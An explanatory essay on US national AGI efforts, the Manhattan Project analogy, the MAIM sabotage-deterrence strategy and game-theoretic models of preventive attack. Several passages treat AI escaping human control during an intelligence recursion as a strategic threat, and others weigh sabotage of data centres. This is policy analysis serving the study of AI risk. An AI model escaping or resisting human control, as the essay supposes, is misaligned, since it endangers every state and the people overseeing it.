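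| Wright's "Manhattan Project 2", February 2025 | Victory in a race | No | No |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Dominance", mostly meaning market leadership | No | Many measures, no AGI project |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | "Dominance" in technology | No | Creates a science programme without funding it |
| Commission, November 2025 | Mainly industrial and technical leadership | Not among its main topics | No AGI project |
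| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Military dominance | Not as a goal | Projects to use AI |
| Renaming order, September 2026 | Neither | Superintelligence, as a new name for AI | No |
| Commission, November 2026 | Leadership and protection from China | Not among its main topics | No AGI project |
| House committees, November 2026 | Market leadership | No AGI goal | Asks for American open-weight models |

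None of these documents openly calls for a strategic monopoly. The commission's first recommendation comes closest, but the commissioners did not say that the United States should stop others from getting AGI afterwards. A government planning such a monopoly would probably not announce it, so the documents are limited evidence of American intentions. The lack of a funded project is stronger evidence, because an effort on the scale that Aschenbrenner describes would be very hard to hide in the federal budget.

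### What the Genesis Mission does

The Genesis Mission is a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The government holds what the order calls the world's largest collection of scientific datasets, built up over decades of federally funded work. The order requires the Energy Department to combine these data with the national laboratories' supercomputers and commercial cloud computing in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Scientists can then train models for a particular field, such as materials or biology, and use AI agents to propose hypotheses and plan experiments.

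The most ambitious part would connect these agents to laboratory robots. An agent would choose an experiment, a robot would carry it out, and the result would help the agent choose the next one. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) calls this a "closed-loop" platform. It only partly resembles an intelligence recursion. Both let AI direct research with less human involvement, but a recursion improves the AI doing the research, while the Genesis Mission is mostly meant to improve things like batteries, reactors and drugs.

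Tech Policy Press lists six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, leads the effort overall, and Wright is responsible for carrying it out. Wright had 60 days to identify at least 20 national challenges and 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to a department press release that McKenzie (2025) quoted.

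The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals for the Genesis Mission, the largest response in its history, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports. The proposals came from all 50 states, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), and fewer than 6% were selected. In October the department awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, about $13 million each on average, bringing the first-year total to 297 projects.

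The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) shows what the work involves. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer model of its demonstration fusion device. The University of California San Diego will lead a project to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that AI trained on it can help engineer hardier crops. Other teams will look for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, design chips that survive radiation, and run particle accelerators with less human help. The department describes much of this as "Super Intelligence", as the September order requires. These are useful but specialised tools, and a rival would gain little security by sabotaging them.

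After one year, the mission has made more progress in organising research than in making discoveries. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that the department has unveiled the platform and chosen research teams, and that a consortium of outside organisations has grown from about 40 members in July to about 70. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said that making old datasets usable by AI still requires a huge amount of work. One year is too short to judge a ten-year goal, especially since most of the projects began in July or later.

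### How far this is from what the commission wanted

The Genesis Mission differs most clearly from the Manhattan Project in its funding. Wilkinson reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission. That is around 4% of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost at the same share of today's economy. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much on capital investment in a little over two days. The agencies have promised this money rather than spent it, and it is unclear how much of it is new. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil denied diverting other research funds to the mission.

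Congress has been less willing than the White House to fund the mission. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's office for AI and quantum technology in the 2027 budget year, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for work on the mission across three of the department's offices. The commission had requested secure multiyear funding, but until lawmakers agree on a budget, the department is operating at last year's funding levels under a temporary measure that expires on 11 December. "We are limited by funding", Gil told Wilkinson, though he also said the programme was making good progress.

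The commission also wanted the government to pay AI companies under long contracts until they had built AGI, whereas in the Genesis Mission companies have promised the government $2.5 billion in help, mostly computing power and access to their models. The companies keep control of those models and continue to develop more powerful ones for their own purposes. The order doesn't give them a DX rating or require them to pool their chips. The mission therefore resembles the arrangement in which private laboratories work with some public support, and that support goes mainly to science.

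The mission could still become part of a national AGI project. The order calls for computers that can support "large-scale model training" and systems that meet national security requirements, and its aims include a "dramatic acceleration in AI development" as well as in AI use. A later administration could add much more money and a different goal. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the order as an organisational and planning framework, and repurposing such a framework is easier than creating one. But the new project would still lack what it needed most, because companies would have the best models, most of the chips and most of the leading researchers. A rival would probably notice if the government tried to acquire them.

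### The dispute over the Manhattan Project analogy

Defenders of the analogy use it to argue for urgency and for contracting with industry. Kuiken told Axios that an AGI project would need contracts with AI companies, and that both the bomb and the moon landing had come from contracts with industry. He wanted a "North Star project", a goal clear enough to direct a large effort, and left the details to the executive branch. On this reading, the commission's comparison does not call for building secret cities or putting OpenAI under military control.

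Kuiken had a point about the contractors, since companies such as DuPont built and ran much of the Manhattan Project. But they were working on a weapon that only the government could own. An AI company with a federal contract would keep selling its models to the public and would have its own reasons to release them early or keep them private. The analogy supports Kuiken's idea of how to pay for the work but doesn't address who would control the result.

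The White House has not settled on one analogy either. Its order on the Genesis Mission invokes the Manhattan Project, while the announcement issued the same day names the Apollo programme as the mission's inspiration. A speechwriter could use both as examples of Americans achieving something difficult with public money. A foreign government would see a larger difference, because Apollo was a public race for prestige that ended in a televised moon landing, while the Manhattan Project secretly built a weapon that the United States used within a month of first testing it. Officials who only want to convey effort and ambition could cite Apollo and alarm fewer people.

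Adam Tooze, an economic historian at Columbia University, rejects the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb in *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), published by Caixin in October 2026. He thinks the comparison sanitises the danger and is meant to create urgency and drama while also offering some reassurance, presumably because people know that the United States got the bomb first. Tooze considers it unprecedented that a technology with such geopolitical importance came out of the private sector, from the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. The government, which decided what to build and why in 1942, is now trying to direct companies that had already made both decisions themselves.

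Tooze's objection is persuasive as a description of the present. It would be weaker if the government took over the leading laboratories, as Aschenbrenner expects, because the state would again decide the goal. But the project would still inherit its models, staff and habits from a commercial industry, and officials might find these hard to change.

Rebecca Gibbons made a broader critique in the defence magazine War on the Rocks in September 2026, arguing that nuclear analogies in general are misdirecting American AI policy. She examines command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. Supporters of restraint also use nuclear analogies. Some want an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the International Atomic Energy Agency, and MAIM takes its name and much of its logic from mutual assured destruction. If Gibbons is right, both MAIM and the national AGI project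 rely too heavily on nuclear history.

Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear command and control useful as a warning about giving individuals so much responsibility. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, and the heads of a few AI companies can similarly decide to release models that might harm millions of people. But the comparison fails on timing, because a nuclear weapon does its damage soon after the launch order, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. The public can also use and improve a released model as they like, and no nuclear power has ever had to consider offering its weapons on those terms.

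Gibbons concludes that the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which conflicts directly with the urgency Kuiken wants the analogy to create. When Axios asked him about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged that there were risks to confront, but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". That is a reasonable answer to which government should have AGI, but it doesn't explain how either government would keep control of it.

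## Why a bid for monopoly would invite sabotage

Kuiken's preference for American democracy would reassure few people in Beijing. The case in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would sabotage an American project comes down to seven steps:

1. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state can threaten the survival of every other state.
2. If the state loses control of it, the AI endangers every state, including the one that built it.
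3. Rivals therefore lose in both cases and cannot safely wait to see which one happens.
4. The project is so large that rivals will notice it before it is finished.
5. Disrupting the project costs much less than defending it.
6. Rivals will therefore act before it is finished.
7. A state that foresees this will not start.

The last two steps predict how governments will behave. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that governments maintain this standoff and make it safer. Oscar Delaney of IAPS distinguishes the prediction, which he calls "descriptive MAIM", from the recommendation, "normative MAIM", because responses to the paper have sometimes confused them. Someone could expect the sabotage and still think that relying on it is a terrible way to manage AI.

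### What has to be true at each step

A controlled superintelligence threatens the survival of a nuclear-armed state only if it can overcome that state's nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks concedes in a forum post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, that this is "a high bar". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), emphasizes how quickly the leader could invent and field new weapons more than any particular weapon. The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical, arguing that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Delaney adds that states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that an attack destroying nearly all of an arsenal might still leave dozens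 of warheads.

But rivals could attack even if they are wrong about this, so long as they think the chance of losing their deterrent is too high to accept. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, traces the race to expectations that the first state to get AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and those expectations could start a war even if they are false.

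The danger from lost control gives more states a reason to object. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would alarm even the builder's allies, since it would put them at risk too. But it would also endanger the builder, so good evidence that a recursion is unsafe should discourage the builder too. If American researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, however, China would have less reason to fear an accident but more reason to fear an American monopoly.

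Waiting is also riskier than in a nuclear standoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two in a game-theoretic model. A nuclear power can risk waiting because it can retaliate after an attack, but the loser of an AGI race cannot retaliate. If the winner's AI escapes control, both sides are ruined. The model assumes that the winner dominates every domain, so it shows what follows from that belief but is not evidence that the belief is true.

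Rivals would also have to notice the project in time. Hendrycks said in a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), that China hardly needs to expand its spying because the United States is "basically an open book in terms of AI". However, a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its AIs are answering customers or designing their successors. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, discusses this difficulty.

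The idea of destroying data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that such plans assume outsiders can detect and interrupt AI progress at some level before it is too late. Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years.

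For now, disrupting an AI project probably takes fewer resources than defending one. Hendrycks and Khoja point to conspicuous data centres full of expensive hardware, lax security at most laboratories and fragile supply chains for chips. Fixing these weaknesses would take a long time and slow down research. But an attacker also has to consider retaliation, and its losses from that could far exceed the resources it spent on the attack.

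The argument is weakest at its last step, from expected sabotage to restraint. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose rival sabotages it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state which tried anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, would reveal its hostile intentions and would face further escalation. They doubt that any government would persist under those conditions. They add that threats aimed specifically at recursion could push a determined state towards slower and safer methods. This is a good reason to think MAIM could be useful, but slowing a project achieves less than persuading a state never to start it.

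The argument depends most on rivals believing that a controlled superintelligence would threaten their survival. If they thought their nuclear weapons would still protect them, an American lead would be a setback they could bear, and an attack on a nuclear power would be hard to justify. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance of Chinese attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States then backs down also at 60%. Multiplied together, these figures, which are one researcher's guesses, give MAIM about a 25% chance of working as Hendrycks and colleagues predict. They also imply about a 17% chance of a dangerous confrontation in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down.

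Supporters of a national project will find it hard to deny that it would threaten China, because they want it for the military advantage they expect it to bring. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally. If both assumptions are true, China would also understand that superintelligence brings such an advantage.

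A supporter could still bet that China won't understand in time. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he was describing a later stage and that China was not yet thinking in these terms. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence. They expect many policymakers to dismiss the idea as science fiction until there is concrete evidence. This makes a preventive attack less likely for now, but it also undermines MAIM, since a government that sees no danger has no reason to threaten anyone. Delaney's policy suggestions for people who prefer MAIM to an American race therefore include making China more worried about superintelligence.

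### Six ways an American project could end

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the argument with a branching diagram that starts with an American decision to launch a Manhattan Project for superintelligence and leads to six endings. In the diagram, a "superweapon" is a new weapon that gives its owner overwhelming power, and "omnicide" is the death of everyone.

| Does China sabotage the project? | Who gets ahead? | What happens in the recursion? | Ending |
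|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not decided | The project is disrupted | Escalation |
| No | China | China loses control | Omnicide |
| No | China | China keeps control and builds a superweapon | China crushes the United States |
| No | United States | The United States loses control | Omnicide |
| No | United States | The United States keeps control and builds a superweapon | The United States crushes China |
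| No | United States | The United States keeps control but gets no superweapon | Escalation |

In the last row, the project runs without interference and stays under control, but the resulting AI isn't powerful enough to change the balance of power. Beijing still condemns the attempt at monopoly, which causes a severe crisis. China would have learned that the United States was willing to try, and might fear that a second attempt would succeed. It might also doubt that the first had failed, since a government with a new superweapon could keep it secret. A national project could therefore do serious diplomatic damage even if superintelligence proved impossible.

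This ending is plausible, but it requires odd timing. A Chinese government angry enough to cause a crisis over a failed project would probably have tried to disrupt the project while it was running. For the crisis to come only after the failure, China would have to discover the American aim late or hesitate until the danger had passed.

Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project, but this is their judgement, because the diagram gives no probabilities for its branches. They also assume that a state with a superweapon would use it to crush its rival, although Aschenbrenner wants the winner to offer other countries a share of the benefits. Nearly all of these endings could also follow from a race between private companies, so the diagram is better evidence against racing than against government ownership in particular. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly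 say that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing to superintelligence in general.

### The escalation ladder

Cold War strategists ranked hostile acts by severity on an "escalation ladder", so that each side could see how far a conflict had gone. Hendrycks and colleagues propose one for AI that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres or their power plants. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also want countries to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would do less harm to civilians.

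The ladder should let a state stop a project with as little force as possible and also serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if other communication fails, a state can use an early, limited attack to warn a rival that the rival has crossed a line. Delaney similarly expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a war.

Covert sabotage is poorly suited to this second purpose, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons and engineers might never realise that someone had interfered. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter a state from starting it. That is a fair answer for deterrence by denial. But a state that wants to send a particular warning has to make its sabotage noticeable, and it then loses much of the protection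 of secrecy.

The milder options also have to keep working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, favour deterrence over a race because it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up. But they warn that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think war would be much more likely if the other side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

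### What MAIM asks of the United States

MAIM would leave most American AI policy intact. On the Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks said he did not expect companies to halt voluntarily, and that countries could keep competing in robotics, AI chips and drones. He also wants companies to test their models for catastrophic misuse before release, which he thinks would take about a week. The United States would have to give up its attempt at monopoly and any intelligence recursion that it ran alone.

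It would also have to leave its own projects fairly easy to spy on and disrupt. Hendrycks argued on the podcast against trying to secure American laboratories against foreign intelligence services. He thinks this would take many years, make the companies less competitive and leave the standoff less stable. Many officials would find it hard to accept leaving the projects exposed, especially after a year in which Washington has tried to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models and getting access to American chips.

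MAIM requires deterrence as well as restraint. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in favour of the strategy, urges the United States to make clear that it will respond to destabilising AI projects elsewhere.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, that states could treat it as an act of war, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect diplomatic norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Self-defence is a persuasive description if a rival is about to gain a superweapon, but much less so if the project may be years from success, may never succeed, and may belong to a company that wants to sell software.

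### Where the line falls, and who would judge it

Hendrycks and Khoja say disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival state had a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human direction, a process known as recursion. They reject "AGI" as a threshold for disruption because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid. Recursion is more specific, but laboratories could approach it gradually. Delaney warns of "salami-slicing", in which a country expands its computing power and training runs in steps too small to provoke a response.

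Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the line has to be exact. The United States has never specified which attacks would lead to retaliation, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Laws also use words like "reasonable" without defining them. Neither comparison fits very well. A recursion would take place inside a company's computers, where it would be harder to detect than a blackout. The legal comparison also depends on a court to decide what was reasonable, and no court has authority over the United States and China.

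Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. The most frightened state with the means to attack would therefore set the limit for everyone. That state might not be China, which can hope to catch up. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging rivals or stealing their models.

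The private race has not yet crossed the line as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, because people still direct the research. But the companies are moving towards it. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already mark the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in 2025 that most frontier AI companies were planning for a recursion, and quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A Chinese analyst could reasonably read that as a plan for dominance, even if Amodei had no government programme in mind.

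Political backing makes the companies' aims still harder to interpret. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, noted that the Trump administration had announced Stargate, a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure, before *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. Private companies were to provide the money and planned to use the data centres commercially, but a rival could still see a president promoting Stargate while the energy secretary talked about a new Manhattan Project.

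The United States could also break the rule without its government deciding to. A company might begin a recursion for profit, and China would have little reason to care whether Washington had approved it. To comply, the government would need to know how far each laboratory had automated its research and have the power to stop that work. Hendrycks expects companies to proceed as fast as they can, so MAIM seems to require much stronger domestic regulation than its emphasis on foreign sabotage suggests.

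### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want to prevent superintelligence forever. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to open their projects to inspection, because a state that can prove its AI work is harmless has less to fear. AI systems might eventually carry out some of these inspections, examining code on site and reporting only whether a facility is building a dangerous model, so that companies could keep their trade secrets. States could also agree on joint "off-switches" for stopping a project, which would replace unilateral sabotage.

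Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that once countries can verify each other's restraint, they would pursue a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. States would eventually build superintelligence, but no single state would own it.

This ending depends on the kind of verification that Hendrycks and colleagues say a moratorium lacks. Their position is still consistent, because under MAIM states could enforce restraint through sabotage while they improved inspections. But if inspections never became good enough, the standoff would have no obvious end, and Delaney points out that each side would then feel pressure to break out first.

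The participants would also have to agree on when a recursion was safe enough to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the risk of losing control close to a limit used in the Manhattan Project. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Compton's colleagues could calculate that risk from known physics, but nobody can yet estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence nearly as precisely. A state that was falling behind would also have good reason to argue for a higher limit.

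## When a rival would attack: the preventive calculation

Until states agree on such a limit, each must decide for itself whether to attack a rival's project or tolerate it. Attacks take resources and can go wrong, so a threatened state would normally prefer a deal. Political scientists have a well-developed explanation for why the two sides might fail to reach one.

### Why a fast shift in power makes bargains fail

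War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement would usually leave both better off than fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that each side knows its own strength better than the other does and has reason to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state that will soon be much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength.

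Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning all of it and would lose 10 in the fighting, so each expects 40 from a war. Both would rather split the territory equally. But one of them is rising, and its chance of winning will soon jump to 90%. It could then expect 80 from a war and would refuse any smaller share, which would leave the declining state with 20 at most. The declining state does better by fighting now for an expected 40. The rising state would promise to keep the equal split, because it prefers 50 to the 40 it expects from an early war. But no one could enforce that promise once it was stronger, so the declining state attacks.

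The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning grew by one percentage point a year for 40 years, it could offset the declining state's small loss each year with an immediate concession, such as money or a strip of land. The declining state would never lose enough by waiting one more year to justify a war. A sudden jump leaves no time for such gradual concessions, and nothing handed over today could make up for losing almost all influence afterwards. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of technological progress in a few years describes such a jump.

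An American government close to superintelligence would be in the position of the rising state. Even if it sincerely offered China a share of the benefits, a later president could withdraw the offer, and by then China could do little about it.

### The strike condition

A short inequality can show what the decision to attack depends on. It is an illustration devised for comparing the replies to MAIM, not a result from the research literature, and the numbers below are invented. A rival gains by attacking if

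**s(pD + rK) > C**

- p is the chance that the project brings its owner dominance.
- D is the rival's loss if it is dominated.
- r is the chance that humans lose control of the AI.
- K is the rival's loss if that happens.
- s is the share of the danger that an attack would remove.
- C is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation.

Let p = 0.3, D = 100, r = 0.1 and K = 300. The expected harm is 0.3 × 100 = 30 from domination and 0.1 × 300 = 30 from lost control, for a total of 60. If an attack would remove half of this (s = 0.5), the rival gains 30, which is more than C = 20, so attacking is worthwhile. Neither danger alone would justify an attack, because removing half of either one gains the rival only 15.

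Each of the main replies to MAIM is meant to change one term in the calculation. The table changes one term at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Change | Gain from attacking | Cost | Matching reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | |
| s falls to 0.25 | 15 | 20 | Protect the project |
| C rises to 35 | 30 | 35 | Threaten the saboteur |
| D falls to 20 | 18 | 20 | Make an American lead acceptable |
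| r falls to 0.01 | 16.5 | 20 | Use the lead to make AI safer |

Any one of these changes stops the attack, but some are large. To deter the rival by safety alone, the builder would have to cut the chance of losing control from 10% to about 3%, and the rival would have to believe it had done so. Smaller changes can also stop the attack in combination. If s fell to 0.4, D to 80 and r to 0.08, the gain would be 19.2, just below the cost.

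Attacks that would lose the attacker little are much harder to prevent. A covert cyberattack that removed only a tenth of the danger would still be worth 6, so a rival would gain from it if it expected to lose less than that. A state that would lose almost nothing by attacking has little reason not to try, even when it will probably fail, as Karl Mueller of RAND argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A threat of war could therefore deter missile strikes on American data centres without stopping Chinese cyberattacks.

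Mueller sorts the ways of averting a preventive attack into three strategies: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". In the strike condition, these mostly act on s, C and D respectively. He has no separate strategy for lowering r, which accounts for half of the danger in the example, because he is mainly concerned with what states fear from each other.

### What the condition leaves out

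The inequality compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can also wait. Waiting would give it better evidence about p and r, and it might discover that the project was failing. But s could fall in the meantime as the developer fortified its data centres or stored copies of the model in more places. A government that expected to lose its chance might therefore attack on weak evidence.

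Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, both writing in the RAND and Perry World House volume, disagree about whether a faster race would make this worse. Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states have to guess at each other's capabilities, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage answers that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Fearon's commitment problem gives another reason to doubt Kreps's argument. A short race would leave less time for miscalculation, but power would shift in a single jump that the states could not bargain over. Her argument also depends heavily on transparency, which a secret national project would not provide.

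The condition also treats its terms as known, but leaders have to act on what they believe about them. Mueller expects these beliefs to matter more than what AGI can really do or when it arrives. He adds that Chinese leaders might not want to attack, and might instead let the Americans do the expensive research, steal what they could and hope to put it to use faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies theories of war to a rapid advance in AI, adds that national pride could make leaders refuse agreements that would serve their people.

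The third omission is that many attacks only delay a project. The condition assumes that an attack removes the danger, but the developer may rebuild with better protection. In the example, a rival that had to attack three times, at a cost of 20 each, would bear a total cost of 60, as much as the whole danger was worth. A delay can still be valuable if the attacker uses it to catch up. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so an attack that set American developers back six months could remove most of their lead. A country ten years behind in building a nuclear bomb would have gained much less from the same delay.

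### How likely researchers think an attack is

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) made the most direct attempt to assess the danger. They asked whether AGI could give states reason to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. They built a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied it to three scenarios.

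Import AI quotes the four variables from a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They are:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect;
- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The expected shift corresponds to p and D in the strike condition, effectiveness to s, and cost to C. Believing that conflict is inevitable makes domination look worse, because a state that expects its rival to attack or exploit it has more to fear from the rival's strength. None of the four variables covers the danger of losing control of the AI.

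Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It would be highest if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and especially if they also expected the change to come quickly and the first state to keep its lead. These are roughly the beliefs Aschenbrenner wants American officials to adopt.

In *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that this creates a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. If they convince governments that AGI will transform the balance of power, they may make an attack more likely, but if they keep quiet, governments will be unprepared. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but he expects that companies seeking investment will drown out any government that follows this advice.

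Burdette and Demelash's other main finding, a less expected one, is that they think a preventive attack is relatively more likely from a state that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one than from a state without AGI that wants to stop a rival from getting it. The strike condition suggests some possible reasons. A state with AGI would know much more about what the technology can do, while a state without it would have to risk war based on a forecast. The state with AGI might also be able to use it to attack more effectively or with fewer losses.

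MAIM focuses mostly on attacks by the state that is behind. If Burdette and Demelash are right, attacks by the leader deserve at least as much attention. Some American analysts already consider such an attack. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has written that if China made a surprise breakthrough and came close to AGI, Washington should consider military strikes on its data centres, including before the system was finished. He says officials should also weigh the risk of a wider war.

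Oscar Delaney of IAPS seems much more pessimistic than Burdette and Demelash about Chinese attacks, but his estimate assumes that China already fears disempowerment, and it includes sabotage short of war. The two assessments are compatible if China does not have this fear, or if it does but keeps its attacks covert.

Other work from RAND also distinguishes sabotage from war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the race as a series of games and found that mutual sabotage was the dominant equilibrium, the outcome the players' incentives kept leading to. The possibility of preemptive strikes made the race even less stable. When Root added dangers that threaten every player, such as misuse and misalignment, the players had more reason to cooperate to limit the technology's spread. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,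 an essay in RAND's newsletter on AGI, examines the preventive wars that great powers have fought and casts doubt on whether a threat to start one over AI would be credible. Together, these works make a long campaign of interference seem more plausible than a sudden bombing of data centres.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Fearon argues that p should be close to zero between nuclear powers, at least if dominance means being able to conquer or coerce a rival. He thinks AGI is unlikely to enable either a disarming surprise attack or a nearly perfect defence.

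A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work, and nobody could rehearse them together under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. A cyberattack on the rival's command system would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or overthrow the government. The defender could also guard against a cyberattack by disconnecting its systems and using printed code tables.

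A perfect defence would be harder still. The other side could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the country in advance. Fearon notes that governments have never managed to stop drug smuggling. He also reports a colleague's suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the great powers could keep them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake.

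Fearon uses North Korea to show what even a small arsenal can do. The country has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between major powers resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, won by whoever will run the greater risk of nuclear war. An AGI that made the United States several times richer would not make it more willing than China to run that risk over something China considered vital.

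If Chinese leaders fully accepted this argument, p would be zero in the worked example and the gain from an attack would fall to 15, too little to justify it. Fearon concludes that there is little reason for an intense arms race or for preemptive attacks.

Fearon's argument has some gaps. He accepts that AGI could weaken existing nuclear forces until their owner adapted, and that the rush to adapt would create further dangers. A state that expected technology to advance as fast as Aschenbrenner predicts might doubt that it could adapt in time. Chinese leaders could not rule out a successful American disarming strike, even though an American president could not be sure of success. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, so his argument does not address the danger of losing control of AI.

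### How often states have attacked nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest historical comparison. They also threatened to shift the balance of power, took years to complete and depended on large sites that an attacker could hit.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. In July 1963, President Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against it or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

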